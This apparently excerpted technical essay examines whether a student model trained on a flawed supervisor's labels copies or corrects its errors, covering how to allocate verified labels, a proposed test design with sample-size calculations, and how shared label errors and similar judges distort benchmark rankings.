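Without verified labels, a developer can compare the student's decisions with the supervisor's, but the comparison doesn't show which is right where they differ. In the example, they differ on 40 questions. The student's accuracy is 92% if it is right on all 40 and 84% if the supervisor is.

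Li and Cai prove a more general result, which they illustrate with two possible worlds. Three independent inputs, u, z and v, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so from many such predictions it learns 2u + z. The true value is u/2 + v in one world and its negative, −u/2 − v, in the other. Because the inputs are independent, a prediction's mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and those of the true value.

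| True value | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | student is worse by 1 |
| −u/2 − v | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 | student is better by 3 |

The student discards v in both worlds. In one, v is something the supervisor had right, so a developer should use the supervisor directly. In the other, v is part of the supervisor's error, so a developer should train the student. The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student are identical in both worlds, so no method that relies on them alone can choose correctly more than half the time in both.

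Adding a second supervisor doesn't help to tell whether the errors were corrected or copied. Li and Cai's example includes one that predicts −2u + z − v, and training on its labels helps in exactly the world where training on the other's labels hurts. The best mixture gives one supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the other 3/8, but which gets the larger weight depends on the world. These figures apply to a linear student and squared error, but the problem is broader, because the same predictions can be right or wrong depending on the truth.

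Clean labels provide the missing information, which is how the true value relates to the part of the supervisor's prediction that the student discards. In this example, one exact label is enough, because when u and v are both 1, the true value is 1.5 in one world and −1.5 in the other. If the clean labels are noisy, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain or loss to be detected, and it also grows with the number of separate comparisons. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, getting every comparison right 90% of the time took about 175 labels for two unrelated comparisons and 749 labels for 256 comparisons.

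### Where to spend clean labels

A developer can find out whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor by verifying only the 40 questions on which they differ, because on the other 960 both are right or both are wrong. But all the copied errors are among those 960, so checking the disagreements can reveal corrections and new mistakes but not copying.

Choosing the other questions at random is inefficient. In the example where the student copied all the borderline errors, only one in twelve of the 960 agreements is an error, compared with 40% of the borderline questions. A random sample of 400 from the whole test would include about 80 borderline questions.

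Random samples can also miss a rare subject. If a subject makes up a share p of the questions, n random anchors all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, a term that appears in Li and Cai's formula for the resulting loss. For example, 100 anchors have a 37% chance of missing a subject that makes up 1% of the questions. A developer who suspects a blind spot, such as the capitals of former states, should sample that subject deliberately.

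A judging model can reduce the work if its error rates are known for the kind of questions it judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers on a small verified set, then accounts for those rates in a statistical test on a larger unverified set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that uneven judge performance can bias an evaluation, and includes a version of its method that estimates performance separately for different groups of outputs. In the 1,000-question example, applying the supervisor's average error rate of 12% to the borderline questions would predict 24 wrong labels there instead of the actual 80.

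*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed. If the judge is weaker than the student, a test that needs 400 verified labels without a judge would therefore still need at least 200 with one.

### A test for copied errors

A sound test needs a dataset whose true labels the researchers can establish, so that they can hide some of them from the student. It would have four steps:

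1. Before training, sample many answers from the student to each question and sort the questions by success rate.
2. Verify the reference answers to a set of held-out questions, most of them near the boundary, and use them to work out the right honesty labels.
3. Train copies of the same student on the supervisor's labels, on true labels, and on true labels with equally many errors placed at random.
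4. Have the supervisor label the held-out questions, and count how often each student repeats its errors in each range of success rates.

Ten answers per question are too few to sort the questions reliably. A question with η = 0.9 has a 7% chance of a measured success rate of 70% or less, which could place it among the borderline questions. With 50 answers, the chance is below one in a thousand. The answers used for sorting should also be separate from those the supervisor used for labelling. Otherwise, a lucky run of correct answers could both produce a wrong "answer" label and make the question look well known, which would hide a boundary error.

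A wrong answer key can make a question the student knows perfectly look completely unknown, so the verified set also needs some questions from outside the boundary. If the developer has already used some verified questions to choose a new cut-off for abstaining, the final test needs different ones.

The held-out questions must be new to the student. Goel and colleagues found that their students returned to their initial beliefs more often on new questions than on those they had trained on. Running the supervisor several times on each question also helps, because it shows which errors the supervisor makes repeatedly. Only those errors should be counted, since a student cannot learn to reproduce a chance error on a question it has never seen.

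The comparison students are necessary because, with only two labels, a student that gets a question wrong where the supervisor did always matches the supervisor's answer, even if it made the mistake independently. Suppose a student trained on the supervisor's labels repeats 60% of the supervisor's boundary errors, while one trained on true labels makes 30% of the same mistakes and one trained on labels with random errors makes 35%. Then the flawed labels account for 30 percentage points, 25 of which depend on where the errors fall rather than how many there are.

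In the example, placing the errors at random would reduce the number on borderline questions from 80 of the 120 to about 24 and remove any pattern in the errors. A fourth student could separate these effects if it were trained on labels with random errors on 40% of borderline questions and 5% of clear ones. Those labels would differ from the supervisor's only in the pattern of errors.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a classifier to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option that models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. They note that they cannot tell whether the larger loss came from the similarity of the options or the consistency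 of the errors, because they did not test consistent errors between unrelated options.

Each kind of student also needs several training runs. Khan and Misri found that two models trained on the same correct labels, but with different random seeds, gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions on average. A single pair of students could therefore differ by that much even if their labels were identical.

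Researchers may not have to build all the data themselves. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes TRIVIA+, a dataset with carefully checked labels and several flawed sets of labels for the same examples. One flawed set comes from a judging model that is 74.9% accurate, others reproduce human annotators' errors, and another contains randomly flipped labels. The labels mark hallucinations rather than whether a model should abstain, so researchers would still have to measure what their student model knows.

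### How many questions the test needs

With 400 verified borderline questions, the 95% margin of error on a student's error rate is about 5 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 0.048.

That is enough to distinguish a student that is wrong on 40% of the borderline questions from one that is wrong on 30%. The count of repeated errors is less precise because it uses only the questions the supervisor got wrong. With 160 such questions, the margin is about 8 points for one student and about 11 for the difference between two students whose mistakes are unrelated. The 25-point difference above would be clear, but a 10-point difference would not. Reducing the margin for one student to 5 points takes about 400 supervisor errors, or about 1,000 verified borderline questions.

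### Test labels that share the training errors

A held-out question is new to the student, but its label may not be independent of the training labels. If the same supervisor labels both sets, copying the supervisor raises a student's score. In the 1,000-question example, scoring against the supervisor's labels reverses the students' ranking.

| Student | True accuracy | Accuracy by the supervisor's labels |
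|---|---|---|
| Copies every error | 88% | 100% |
| Corrects only clear questions | 92% | 96% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 88% |

Something similar happens in image classification. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Five workers reviewed each suspect example that was checked. The researchers compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller one, went from last to first.

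This reversal is partly arithmetic, because a prediction cannot match both the wrong label and the right one. But it also means that the larger network reproduced the labelling errors more often on images it had not trained on. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn systematic errors more easily, though they did not establish the cause. Correcting the labels barely changed the rankings on the full test set, because the affected images made up only 2.9% of it. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

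Corrections matter more when errors are common. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and some models that had the best F1 scores under the original labels fell to the bottom of the ranking.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests models on the running time and memory use of programs, reasonably counters that wrong test labels lower every model's score and so largely cancel out when one compares models. This holds if the models are about equally likely to give the wrong answers that are marked correct. It fails when one student learned from the supervisor that produced the test labels and another learned from true labels, because the errors then raise the first student's score and lower the second's.

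Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, warn that systematic errors in both training and validation labels can make a model's evaluation misleading. The size of the distortion depends on how many errors there are. Khan and Misri's training and test labels came from the same language model, and a model from another family labeled 3.5% of the test items differently. Scoring their classifier against the second model's labels lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point or less on most test sets. The distortion could be much larger on the borderline questions in the 1,000-question example, where 40% of the labels are wrong.

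A judge can introduce the same bias without supplying any labels in advance. Goel and colleagues had language models grade answers without reference answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Training a student on a supervisor's labels may make their mistakes more alike, so the supervisor is a poor judge for that student.

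Two judges can agree and still share the same errors. An and colleagues checked their grading with a second judge from another model family, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's κ between 0.83 and 0.96). But both judges compared the answers with the same reference, so a wrong reference would mislead both. To catch that error, someone would have to check the answer against another source.
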